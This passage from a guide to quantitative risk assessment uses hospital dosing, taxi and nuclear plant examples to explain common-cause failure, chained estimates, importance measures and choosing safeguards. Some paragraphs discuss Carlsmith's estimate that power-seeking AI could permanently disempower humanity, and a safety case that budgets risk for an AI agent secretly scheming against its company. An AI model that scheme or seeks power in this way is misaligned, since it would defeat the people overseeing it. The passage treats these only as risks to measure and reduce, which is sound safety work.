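Even without data on shifts, the assessors can put an upper limit on the effect of a shared cause. Two checks can't both miss an error more often than the better one misses it alone, which is 5% of the time. Pathway A therefore can't exceed 50 per million. If a figure of 50 wouldn't change the hospital's decision, nobody needs to study the overlap.

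Nuclear analysts call this problem *common-cause failure*. Reactors rely on duplicate equipment, and a second backup pump is good protection against a worn bearing in the first. It is poor protection against a flood, or against a technician who makes the same mistake on both. Where analysts can name the shared cause, such as a common power supply, they put it in the fault tree as a single event that feeds both branches. For causes they can't list one by one, they use records of past failures to estimate how often duplicate parts fail together. In the simplest version, the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each pump's failures disables the other pump too. If each pump fails with probability *q*, then

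*P*(both fail) = ((1 − β)*q*)² + β*q*

With *q* at 1 in 100 and β at 0.1, both pumps fail about 11 times in 10,000, compared with once in 10,000 if they were independent. Nearly all of that comes from the β*q* term, so a third identical pump would add very little protection. Having a second copy of the hospital's model check the first copy's drafts would also add very little, because the two copies would miss mostly the same errors.

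THERP, a method used by nuclear analysts, has five levels of dependence between people who check each other's work, from none to complete. If the second person would miss an error with probability *N* when working alone, "moderate" dependence raises this to (1 + 6*N*)/7 once the first person has missed it. For the pharmacist's 0.05, that gives 0.19. The hospital's own figure is almost the same, at 0.0185/0.1 = 0.185. The levels are rules of thumb, but using them is better than assuming independence by default.

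### Abilities that rise together

An AI system's abilities can also be a shared cause of success at several steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, yet most current risk models treat such steps as independent. Touzet and colleagues likewise find that published estimates tend to overlook dependencies.

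Suppose an attack has four steps, and next year's model is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.8 chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 0.2 chance. A strong model would complete all four steps 41% of the time and a weak one almost never, so the overall chance of success is about 21%. Multiplying the average chance at each step, 0.5, four times would wrongly give 6%.

Murray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having experts estimate every step for an AI of the same stated ability. But they don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, even though more people may attempt an attack that usually works.

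Modelling every such link soon becomes impractical. Jackson and colleagues note that five parameters form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Each link also needs an estimate, which may be too uncertain to improve the total. It makes more sense to look for one or two causes that affect many steps, such as a model's general ability or a hospital's staffing.

### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

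Some critics think that multiplying a long series of estimates is a bad method even when done carefully. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. After Trump had got through four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, compared with 74% on prediction markets.

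Yudkowsky blames three errors. People don't revise the probabilities of later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

The first error is leaving out a shared cause. Suppose (with invented numbers) there was a 1 in 4 chance that Trump was an unusually strong candidate, with a 90% chance of getting through each stage, and that otherwise his chance at each stage was 37%. His average chance per stage is still about 50%, but his chance of getting through all six is now 13%. Winning the first four would also be strong evidence that he was an unusually strong candidate, and his chance of winning the last two would then be 76%, close to the markets' estimate.

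The best-known AI example is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimates the probability that advanced AI systems will seek power and permanently take it from humanity by 2070. It breaks this outcome into six premises, estimates the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplies these probabilities to get about 5%. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports superforecasters' later estimates for the same premises. Nate Soares, who thinks the risk is far higher, gave his own rough numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

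| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
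| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

Soares argues that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%, so the total for *n* premises will be close to 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares suspects that much of it comes from the multi-premise format. Soares's own estimate also fell, from 77% with three premises to 69% with six.

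Carlsmith had anticipated the objection, and found that a version with three premises also gave about 5%. This is weak evidence, because Carlsmith already knew the first answer and admits being used to the six premises. Carlsmith also calls the estimate a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and would add a percentage point or two for that. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

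Carlsmith replied to Soares that some outcomes do need many separate things to happen, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery. If one factor drives several steps, the remedy is to make that factor a premise. In Silver's forecast, that factor would have been Trump's skill as a campaigner. The hospital did this when it separated overloaded shifts from the rest.

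Soares also proposed breaking down the opposite outcome, survival. If survival needs enough time, an easy technical problem and a competent research community, then chances of 50%, 75% and 60% leave only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. That is fair, but the exercise is still useful, because an assessor who gets a 5% chance of catastrophe one way and 77% the other has learned that the estimate depends heavily on which outcome is broken down. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which rebuilds Carlsmith's argument with probability distributions, similarly reports that people who discussed the model thought its structure leaned towards optimism, but that switching to one that leaned towards pessimism would not solve the problem.

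The superforecasters' figures seem to support Yudkowsky and Soares. The forecasters' estimate for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. But part of that gap may come from multiplying medians. The middle forecaster on one premise may not be the middle forecaster on the next, so the product of the medians can differ from the median of each forecaster's own product, even if every forecaster is consistent.

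Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had ridiculed Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that its probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, though it is hard to adjust one's estimates for a surprise one has only imagined. He also pointed out that businesses successfully use the method to predict how many website visitors will buy something.

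That example suggests the method is safe when the steps can be counted. A business counts how many people reach each page and how many of those go on to the next, so each figure is already conditional on the step before. The hospital can do the same by following wrong drafts through both checks. Carlsmith had to imagine that four unprecedented things had already happened, and then judge the fifth. The more an assessment depends on imagined steps, the more important it is to also estimate the likelihood of the whole pathway without breaking it down. If the two estimates differ, the assessors should look for a shared cause or a missing route before they choose between them.

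*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake. If someone lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each 5% because they are reluctant to go lower, the total comes to about 40%. If the true figure for each is 0.5%, the total should be about 5%. Listing many pathways therefore tends to exaggerate the likelihood of a harm, while splitting a pathway into many steps tends to understate it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

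### Carrying uncertainty through to the total

So far each step has had a single number, but the assessors have a range for each. They can combine these ranges with a computer simulation, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks, by repeatedly drawing a value for each step from its range and calculating the total. Multiplying all the low ends together and then all the high ends would give too wide a range, because it is unlikely that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the assessors sort 10,000 simulated totals, the median is in the middle, and removing the lowest 500 and the highest 500 leaves a 90% range.

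If a shared cause affects two steps, the computer must first draw a value for that cause and then use it for both steps. An input that appears in several pathways also needs the same draw in all of them. Otherwise high and low values will tend to cancel out, and the final range will be too narrow. Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to 40% by using low and high estimates for the six premises. Sampling from the ranges narrowed this spread a little but did not capture some of the correlations between premises.

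The mean of the simulated totals can be far above the median. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the chance of success at each is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. There are nine equally likely combinations:

| Chance that both steps succeed | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 per million | 1 |
| 10 per million | 2 |
| 100 per million | 3 |
| 1,000 per million | 2 |
| 10,000 per million | 1 |

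The median is 100 per million, but the mean is about 1,370, nearly fourteen times the median. Eight of the nine combinations are below the mean, because the one at 10,000 accounts for most of the mean. If the two steps always rose and fell together, the median would still be 100, but the mean would be about 3,370.

This attack is probably less likely than 1,370 in a million, but the mean is the better guide to how much harm to expect, and therefore to how much a safeguard would prevent. The mean depends heavily on the highest values, which are the hardest to estimate, so assessors should also report the median and the range.

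The simulation captures the assessors' uncertainty about the rate but not the chance variation in how many wrong doses occur. Even if the hospital knew the rate was 35 per million, one batch of 100,000 orders might contain one wrong dose and the next six. Predicting the number of wrong doses in a year requires a second loop that draws a rate and then draws a number of wrong doses at that rate. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension of their method.

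### Finding the input that matters most

The simplest way to see which estimate matters most is to change one at a time, from the lowest plausible value to the highest, and leave the others at their best guesses. With invented ranges, the hospital gets:

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Total per million orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong records (B) | 2 in 10,000 | 1 to 5 in 10,000 | 25 to 65 |
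| Both checks miss a model error (A) | 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.0185 | 35 to 48.5 |
| Model errors (A) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 | 32.5 to 40 |
| Orders altered by the link (C) | 10 per million | 1 to 15 per million | 32.3 to 36.5 |

The assessors are least sure about the software link in Pathway C, where the highest value is fifteen times the lowest. But Pathway C adds so little to the total that this uncertainty barely affects it. They would learn more about the total by auditing a few thousand records to find out how many are wrong. The best step to measure next may differ from the best step to spend safeguard money on.

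The same test can show which premise contributes most to a disagreement. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% for permanent disempowerment with the superforecasters' 5% lowers the total from 5% to 0.6%. No other single replacement changes the total as much, so that premise is the most worth debating.

Changing one input at a time misses the effect of changing several together. Doubling the rate of model errors adds 5 wrong doses per million, and including the overloaded shifts adds 13.5, but doing both adds 32, because the two effects multiply. To catch this, the assessors can use the simulation to check which input's draws are most closely related to the total.

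Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity tests as a partial check on the quality of risk models that can't be compared with real catastrophes. If the total changes little when an input changes, an error in that input matters less. If the order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent. These tests can't reveal a missing pathway, because they only change inputs already in the model.

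### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A basic fault tree can't easily represent an overloaded shift, because it combines independent events that either happen or don't, and an overloaded shift only makes a check more likely to fail. The hospital can work through the tree twice, once for each kind of shift, and take a weighted average of the results, as the table of shifts did. But with five such causes, each either present or absent, it would need 32 versions of the tree.

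A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. For Pathway A, arrows run from "overloaded shift" to the clinician's and pharmacist's checks. The clinician's table has two entries, 0.55 and 0.05, and the pharmacist's has 0.32 and 0.02. Adding another shared cause, such as a failed computer display, would require one more variable and a few more arrows, without duplicating the rest of the diagram.

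Assessors can also use a network to reason backwards from evidence. Before anything goes wrong, the chance that a shift is overloaded is 10%. If the clinician misses an error, the chance that the shift is overloaded rises to (0.1 × 0.55)/0.1 = 55%. The chance that the pharmacist also misses the error is then 0.55 × 0.32 + 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.185. The estimate for Pathway A should have used this figure, which gives 1 in 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.185, or 18.5 per million.

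The main drawback is the number of estimates. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, and few experts could give sensible estimates for all of them. A shortcut called a noisy-OR gate needs only one number for each cause, the chance that it would produce the effect by itself, but it assumes that the causes act separately. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, tiredness rarely led a clinician to make mistakes unless the display also failed.

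Jackson and colleagues point out that standard networks also can't contain loops. If clinicians check less carefully after months without an error, and more carefully after an accident, the error rate and the checks affect each other. To represent this, assessors need a separate copy of the variables for each period, which again multiplies the number of estimates.

Murray and colleagues combine the two methods, using small fault and event trees for the steps inside a larger Bayesian network. The hospital has only one important shared cause, so a tree for each kind of shift could be enough. A network would be worth the extra work if several causes each affected several steps, or if the assessors wanted to update their estimates after every audit.

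## Choosing safeguards by the risk they remove

Pathway B accounts for 20 of the 28 wrong doses per million that the hospital's assessors can trace to a named pathway, so blocking it could prevent at most 20 wrong doses per million. How many a safeguard would actually prevent depends on how well it works and which other pathways it also blocks. The hospital should therefore spend its safety budget according to how much harm each safeguard prevents for its cost, rather than how likely each pathway is.

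Ranking pathways by likelihood can give a different order from ranking safeguards by the risk they remove per dollar. In the taxi fleet, 60 of every 100 collisions came from missed pedestrians and 30 from bad maps. Suppose better camera software would cost $3 million and prevent 12 collisions, while fresher maps would cost $500,000 and prevent 20. The software would cost $250,000 per collision prevented, and the maps $25,000. The company should buy the maps first, even though the camera pathway is twice as likely.

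### How much depends on one barrier

An *importance measure* is a number saying how much of the total risk depends on one step or barrier. Nuclear engineers mostly use two. *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the risk that passes through a barrier, which is also the share that would disappear if the barrier never failed. *Risk achievement worth* is the factor by which the risk would rise if the barrier always failed. If *R* is the risk now, *R*₀ the risk with a perfect barrier and *R*₁ the risk with a useless one, then

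Fussell-Vesely importance = (*R* − *R*₀)/*R*

Risk achievement worth = *R*₁/*R*

All 28 wrong doses per million get past the pharmacist's check. Without the check, Pathway A would cause 100 per million, B another 100 and C 10, for a total of 210, or 7.5 times as many. These figures leave out the unlisted remainder, because nobody knows how many of those errors the pharmacist catches.

| | Wrong doses per million that pass through it | Share of the 28 | Total if it always failed | Risk achievement worth |
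|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's check | 28 | 100% | 210 | 7.5 |
| Clinician's check | 25 | 89% | 93 | 3.3 |
| Software link | 3 | 11% | About 300,000 | More than 10,000 |

The shares add up to 200% because most wrong doses pass through more than one of the three.

The software link shows why assessors need both measures. Even a perfect link would prevent only 3 wrong doses per million, so the hospital can turn down an expensive replacement without estimating how well it would work. But if an update made the link alter every order, about 3 in 10 orders would end in a wrong dose. The hospital should therefore spend little on improving the link but test it after every update.

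For AI misuse, Murray and colleagues suggest looking for bottlenecks. If one capability of a model enables several pathways, a developer can concentrate its protections on that capability. Murray and colleagues also describe work in which Rodriguez and colleagues treat any step that takes at least 10% of an attacker's total resources as a bottleneck, then estimate how much AI reduces the resources needed for that step. Murray and colleagues prefer to identify bottlenecks by likelihood, which they think may apply to more kinds of risk.

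Importance measures help assessors decide where to look for safeguards, but they aren't enough to choose one. They leave out cost, and they describe only barriers that are perfect or useless, while real safeguards fall in between.

### Spending $500,000

Suppose the hospital has $500,000 and three proposals (the costs and effects are invented). It could use a more accurate model, which would halve the model's errors. It could have staff verify patients' weights and other data in the records, which would cut record errors by 75%. Or it could install a pharmacy check that reads the original data, such as figures from the ward's scales and laboratory, instead of the record. The pharmacy would then miss 2.5% of the wrong orders in Pathway A instead of 5%, 5% in B instead of 20%, and 15% in C instead of 30%.

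| Safeguard | Cost | Removed from A | Removed from B | Removed from C | Total removed (per million) | Removed per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | $200,000 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Record verification | $300,000 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| New pharmacy check | $400,000 | 2.5 | 15 | 1.5 | 19 | 4.75 |

If the hospital buys safeguards in order of benefit per dollar, it will start with record verification. The remaining $200,000 won't pay for the pharmacy check, so the hospital will buy the more accurate model. Together these remove 17.5 wrong doses per million and use the whole budget. The pharmacy check alone would remove 19 and cost $100,000 less.

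This choice doesn't depend on how the assessors treat overloaded shifts, which raise Pathway A from 5 per million to 18.5. With the higher figure, the model and record verification together remove 24.25 per million, and the pharmacy check removes 25.75 if it still halves the misses in A. No change in the likelihood of A or B could reverse the result, because both options halve A and remove three quarters of B, and only the pharmacy check reduces C.

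To make this decision, the assessors need to know how well the new check works. An audit of the records would improve their estimate of the total most, but it wouldn't help them choose. They assumed the check misses 5% of the record errors that reach it. If it misses more than 6.5%, the other two safeguards would prevent more harm. The hospital could test this by putting dummy errors through the check, but it would need around a thousand to tell 5% from 6.5%. If it can't run a trial that large, the check's lower price is a good reason to choose it anyway.

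### When safeguards overlap

The effects of safeguards on the same pathway can't simply be added together. Once record verification has cut Pathway B from 20 wrong doses per million to 5, the pharmacy check removes only 7.75 more: 2.5 from A, 3.75 from B and 1.5 from C. The two safeguards together remove 22.75. Adding their separate effects would give 34, more than the 28 there are to prevent.

Even 7.75 may be too high. The calculation assumes that the pharmacy check would be as likely to catch errors that verification missed as any other errors. But if nobody weighed the patient, neither safeguard has a correct weight to compare with the record, and both will probably miss the error.

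A new safeguard can also weaken an old barrier. Suppose the clinicians relax because of the pharmacy check and miss 20% of the model's errors instead of 10%. The check would then remove nothing from Pathway A, because the extra errors reaching the pharmacy would cancel out the improvement in catching them there. It would remove 16.5 in total, and the hospital would have done better to buy the other two safeguards. After installing the check, the hospital should therefore keep measuring how many errors clinicians miss.

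Some safeguards reduce risk by more together than the sum of their separate effects. At night, an alarm for unusual doses does little if nobody is on duty to respond to it, and a pharmacist on duty may do little without the alarm. An assessor who scores them one at a time might reject both.

The safest way to deal with all these effects is to estimate the risk for each combination of safeguards. Three safeguards make only eight combinations, including buying nothing. Twelve make 4,096, which a computer can still check quickly. For the hospital, the best purchase at each budget is:

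| Budget | Best purchase | Wrong doses removed per million |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | More accurate model | 2.5 |
| $300,000 | Record verification | 15 |
| $400,000 or $500,000 | Pharmacy check | 19 |
| $600,000 | Pharmacy check and more accurate model | 20.25 |
| $700,000 | Pharmacy check and record verification | 22.75 |
| $900,000 | All three | 24 |

Record verification is the best purchase with a budget of $300,000. It is not among the best safeguards to buy with $400,000, but it is again with $700,000. No single ranking of the three safeguards is therefore right for every budget.

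When there are too many combinations to check, assessors can choose one safeguard, recalculate, and rank the rest again. *Prioritizing Risks*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, recommends something similar for construction schedules. Planners find the risk that adds most to the delay, remove it from the model, and rerun the model to find the next. For the hospital, recalculating would show that the pharmacy check removes only 1.9 wrong doses per $100,000 after record verification, instead of 4.75. But the hospital would still make the weaker purchase at $500,000, because it would buy record verification first.

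### What nuclear plants do

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Environmental Standard Review Plan* (1999) explains that companies must consider ways to mitigate severe accidents when they apply to renew a reactor's licence. The *PBAPS License Renewal Application*, for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, starts with the measures that could most reduce the frequency of core damage and the public's exposure to radiation. It then compares the cost of each measure with the risk it would remove.

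The *Beaver Valley Power Station Units 1 & 2 License Renewal Application*, for another plant in Pennsylvania, puts the benefit of eliminating all core damage risk at $5,120,856 over 20 years. Most of that comes from avoiding radiation doses and property damage outside the plant. No improvement to the reactor's safety can be worth more than removing all the risk, so a company can reject a $6 million modification at once. If failures of one valve account for 10% of the cost of accidents, even a valve that never fails is worth only about $512,000.

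The analysts found that existing equipment and procedures covered many of the ideas they considered. The first potentially worthwhile measure they listed for Unit 1 was a change to the emergency procedures for isolating a faulty steam generator. Changing a procedure usually costs much less than new equipment, so it can be worthwhile even if it removes little risk.

Companies may have to revisit the analysis later. Under guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, a company that finds a potentially significant new measure must compare the measure's cost and benefit, and must supplement its earlier analysis if the measure is potentially worth its cost (NEI, 2019). In July 2026 the NRC proposed to revise the part of its regulations that contains this requirement, partly to reduce the burden on companies (ExchangeMonitor, *NRC to make revisions to NEPA use in recent executive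 order rulemaking*, 2026).

The hospital can use the same comparison to decide whether $500,000 is the right budget. Suppose each safeguard will last for a million orders. The pharmacy check would cost about $21,000 per wrong dose prevented. Adding record verification to it would cost another $300,000 and prevent only 3.75 more wrong doses, at $80,000 each. The board would have to decide whether avoiding a seriously wrong dose is worth $80,000, considering the injuries as well as the cost of treatment and compensation.

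Nuclear plants use importance measures for a different purpose, which is to decide how much care to take over the equipment they already have. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) introduced a rule, 10 CFR 50.69, that lets plants base their special requirements for equipment on how much it matters to safety. In a trial guide, the NRC accepted a method for sorting the equipment that the Nuclear Energy Institute had published in July 2005. NEI gives three thresholds and works through an example with a motor-operated valve, valve A, which has two backups:

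| Measure | Threshold | Valve A |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance, added up over all the ways the valve can fail | 0.005 | 0.0108 |
| Highest risk achievement worth for a failure of this valve alone | 2 | 1.7 |
| Highest risk achievement worth for a shared failure with other valves | 20 | 54 |

Equipment that exceeds any of the thresholds is a candidate for the "safety-significant" category, and valve A exceeds two. If valve A alone were out of action, the risk would rise by at most 70%, because valves B and C could do its job. If all three failed to open for the same reason, the risk would be 54 times as high. The threshold for shared failures is higher because losing several valves at once raises the risk more than losing one.

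The valve would have looked less important if the analysts had judged each type of failure separately. It can fail in six ways, and the most important has a Fussell-Vesely importance of only 0.004. All six values are below the threshold, but their sum is more than twice the threshold. Splitting a hazard into many entries can therefore make it look harmless, even when every entry is correct.

Equipment that stays below all three thresholds doesn't automatically go into the low category. The analysts must also raise and lower the rates of human error and shared failures to see whether the equipment then becomes important, and a panel of experts reviews the result. NEI warns that one large risk can mask others, since Fussell-Vesely importance is a share of total risk. If analysts deliberately overestimate the danger of flooding, equipment that has nothing to do with floods will seem less important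 than it is. NEI therefore recommends calculating the measures twice when flooding dominates, once with flooding and once without.

The hospital could make the same mistake. If the assessors put Pathway B at 200 per million to be cautious, the model's share of the risk would fall from 18% to 2%, although its errors would be as harmful as before. A cautious estimate for one pathway can thus lead people to neglect another.

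NEI based its thresholds on values already accepted for similar purposes, and the hospital shouldn't copy them. A reactor has very many components, so a threshold of half a per cent can separate the important ones from the rest. In the hospital's short list, even the software link would exceed that threshold more than twentyfold. The NRC is also rewriting the part of its regulations that contains 10 CFR 50.69. Power Magazine describes a 2026 proposal that combines 17 changes, including more use of risk-based alternatives to fixed requirements.

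### Ranked lists and portfolios

Many organisations score possible projects and fund them from the highest score down until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues that this generally doesn't reduce risk as much as possible, because the benefits of different projects are often uncertain and correlated. Cox criticises the scoring systems used for terrorism, environmental hazards and computer vulnerabilities because they ignore these correlations, and recommends choosing a whole portfolio of projects at once, as investors do.

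Suppose the hospital can afford only two of three equally priced safeguards. The first two rely on the same AI checking program, which has an 80% chance of working on the hospital's patients. If the program works, each of them prevents 10 wrong doses; if it doesn't, neither prevents any. The third is an extra pharmacist, who will certainly prevent 7. The safeguards prevent 8, 8 and 7 wrong doses on average, so a hospital that ranked them by average would choose the two that use the program. Together these prevent 16 on average, but there is a 20% chance that they prevent none. The pharmacist and one of the others would prevent 15 on average and never fewer than 7. A cautious board might well prefer that pair, but it would not find it by ranking the three averages.

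Cox's argument is weaker if the board cares only about the average number of wrong doses. When the benefits of two safeguards add up, the average benefit of the pair is the sum of their separate averages, however closely the benefits are correlated. Ranking can then go wrong only because some safeguards are too expensive for the money left over, as happened with the hospital's $500,000. When safeguards overlap, their benefits don't add up, and ranking them by separate scores can mislead even such a board.

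The engineer Dave Morton collects similar objections in his slides *My Approach to Research*. He quotes Brown and colleagues, who wrote in 2006 about defending critical infrastructure. They point out that a ranked list assumes the best set of *n* + 1 actions is the best set of *n* plus one more, but the two sets may have nothing in common. The hospital's best purchases at $300,000 and $400,000 are an example.

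Ranked lists are still useful when a budget might change. Morton describes the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant whose risk department picks about 50 projects each year from a list of 600 and ranks them. If the budget changes during the year, managers can see from the ranking which project to drop or add next. If they had chosen a single best portfolio instead, they would have to choose again, perhaps after starting work on projects that no longer belonged in it.

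A ranked list can also come close to the best portfolio when every project is small. If the projects don't affect one another, and the hospital buys them in order of benefit per dollar until the next one doesn't fit the budget, the total benefit falls short of the best portfolio's by less than the benefit of that next project. This shortfall is trivial with hundreds of small repairs, but it can be large enough to affect the choice when the hospital is considering three large safeguards.

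*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) recommends a compromise in which managers review the results of simple models that use numbers throughout. This suits most AI systems that do a fixed job. The hospital's whole model fits on one page, and a manager who knows that the clinicians dislike the new check can point that out before anyone buys it.

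### When pathways lead to different harms

So far every pathway has led to the same harm. In practice, one pathway may end in a brief illness and another in death. Assessors then need to multiply each pathway's likelihood by the size of its harm, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks.

Suppose errors in the software link usually move a decimal point, so that patients get ten times the right dose, while an old weight in the record usually causes a smaller overdose. With invented death rates, the hospital gets:

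| Pathway | Wrong doses per million | Share that kill the patient | Deaths per million orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model errs | 5 | 2% | 0.1 |
| B: the record is wrong | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| C: the link alters the order | 3 | 40% | 1.2 |

Pathway C is the least likely of the three but now causes 80% of the deaths. The model and record verification together would prevent 0.2 deaths per million orders, while the pharmacy check would prevent 0.8. Repairing the link could prevent up to 1.2, although it looked like a waste of money when the assessors counted wrong doses instead of deaths.

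The pharmacy check prevents more deaths and more injuries than either of the other two safeguards, so the hospital can choose it without deciding how many injuries are as bad as one death. When one option prevents more deaths and another prevents more injuries, somebody has to set an exchange rate between the two. The Beaver Valley analysts expressed radiation doses and property damage in dollars to get a single total. Setting the rate is a moral judgement as well as a technical one, so assessors should show whether the preferred safeguard changes when they double or halve it.

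An average can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and the certain death of one person have the same expected number of deaths, but a government may reasonably spend more to prevent the first, since a disaster on that scale could overwhelm hospitals. Assessors should include pathways to such disasters in the average and also list them separately.

### Dividing a tolerable total

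Assessors can start with the most risk they are willing to accept and divide it among the pathways, instead of starting with a budget and asking how much risk it can remove. Each team then gets a limit to design for. This avoids the taxi company's problem, where risks that are tolerable separately add up to too much.

A regulator may set the limit. Murray and colleagues give the example of US aviation rules, which limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach that many hours.

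In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried out this approach for AI in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their example is an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write the code for its robots. They drafted a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Its main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Harm counts as unacceptable if it costs more than $10 million, kills anyone or injures more than one person.

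The safety case allots 1 in 20,000 each to harms that involve human malice and harms that don't. It splits the second allowance equally between mistakes and scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each. Scheming means that the agent secretly and intentionally pursues a goal the company doesn't share. As in the hospital's list, each harm belongs to only one branch, but here its dominant cause determines which one.

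Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this rule on mixed cases, which may be common. When they compared their draft with guidance on human insiders, they noted that an AI and a person could cause harm together, with or without the person realising it. Two assessors could easily disagree about which was the dominant cause, and if each left the case to the other's branch, neither would count it.

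They also list as an open problem that the 1 in 10,000 figure has no derivation. The equal splits seem just as arbitrary, since nothing suggests that mistakes and scheming are equally likely or equally hard to prevent. The next division is unfinished. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through the company's own systems, but the draft assigns the entire scheming allowance of 1 in 40,000 to the robots' code. Any chance of harm through the company's systems could therefore push the total over the limit.

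In principle, the branches cover every possible harm, so the draft needs no separate allowance for unlisted pathways. But a pathway that nobody has thought of would still use up part of some branch's allowance, so the target for each branch should be set below its limit.

Setting a limit also doesn't show that a system meets it. To show with 95% confidence, by counting alone, that the rate was below 1 in 40,000, the company would need 120,000 three-month deployments without any scheming harm, by the rule of three. Anyone claiming a rate that low has to calculate it from estimates for the steps and barriers, and may be tempted to adjust those estimates until the result matches the limit.

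Dividing the tolerated risk equally among pathways can also be expensive. Suppose the hospital's board will tolerate 20 wrong doses per million orders. Setting aside 7 for the unlisted remainder leaves 13, or about 4.3 for each named pathway. Record verification alone would bring the total down to 20, with 5 from A, 5 from B, 3 from C and 7 from the remainder. But A and B would exceed their limits of 4.3. The cheapest way to bring every named pathway under 4.3 is to buy both record verification and the pharmacy check, which costs $700,000 instead of $300,000 for record verification alone.

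The hospital can avoid the extra cost by first finding the cheapest combination of safeguards that meets the board's limit, then using the expected results (5, 5 and 3) as the limits for the three pathways. If Pathway B later rose to 8, the team responsible for the records would have to explain why or find another team whose pathway had fallen by at least 3.

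## Attackers who switch to another pathway

The hospital could work out what each safeguard would prevent because preventing one kind of error doesn't make the others more common. Verifying patients' weights, for example, doesn't cause the software link to alter more orders. An attacker who finds one pathway blocked, however, may switch to another, as a burglar who finds the front door locked may try a window. Estimates that hold the use of the other pathways fixed, as importance measures do, therefore overstate how much a safeguard prevents.

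Suppose (the numbers are invented) that criminals can steal a company's data in two ways. They can trick an employee by email, which succeeds 30% of the time, or exploit out-of-date software, which succeeds 20% of the time. In the past, 80% of attacks used email and 20% used software, so the overall success rate was

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%

An email filter would cut the success of email attacks to 5%. If attackers keep to the same split, the overall rate falls to

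0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

An attacker who always picks the route more likely to succeed had a 30% chance of success before the filter. Afterwards, that attacker switches to software and has a 20% chance. The filter prevents a third of this attacker's successes, compared with the 71% that the fixed split implies. A cheaper filter that cut the success rate of email attacks only to 20% would have worked just as well against this attacker, who would still have a 20% chance through software however much further the email rate fell.

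Most attackers are probably somewhere in between. If they had all picked the better route, nobody would have used the software route, yet a fifth of them did. Some may not have known which route was better, and others may have been bad at deceiving people. If half of the email attackers switch, 60% of attacks will use software and the success rate will be 14%. The old split can't show how many will switch, because it predates the filter.

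### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts have argued about this problem most fiercely over bioterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of 28 biological agents. It used a large event tree, and experts gave probabilities for both chance events and terrorists' decisions, such as which target to attack. DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method.

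The council concluded in 2008 that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. It reported mathematical errors and needless complexity, and objected to treating terrorists' decisions as chance events. It wrote that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

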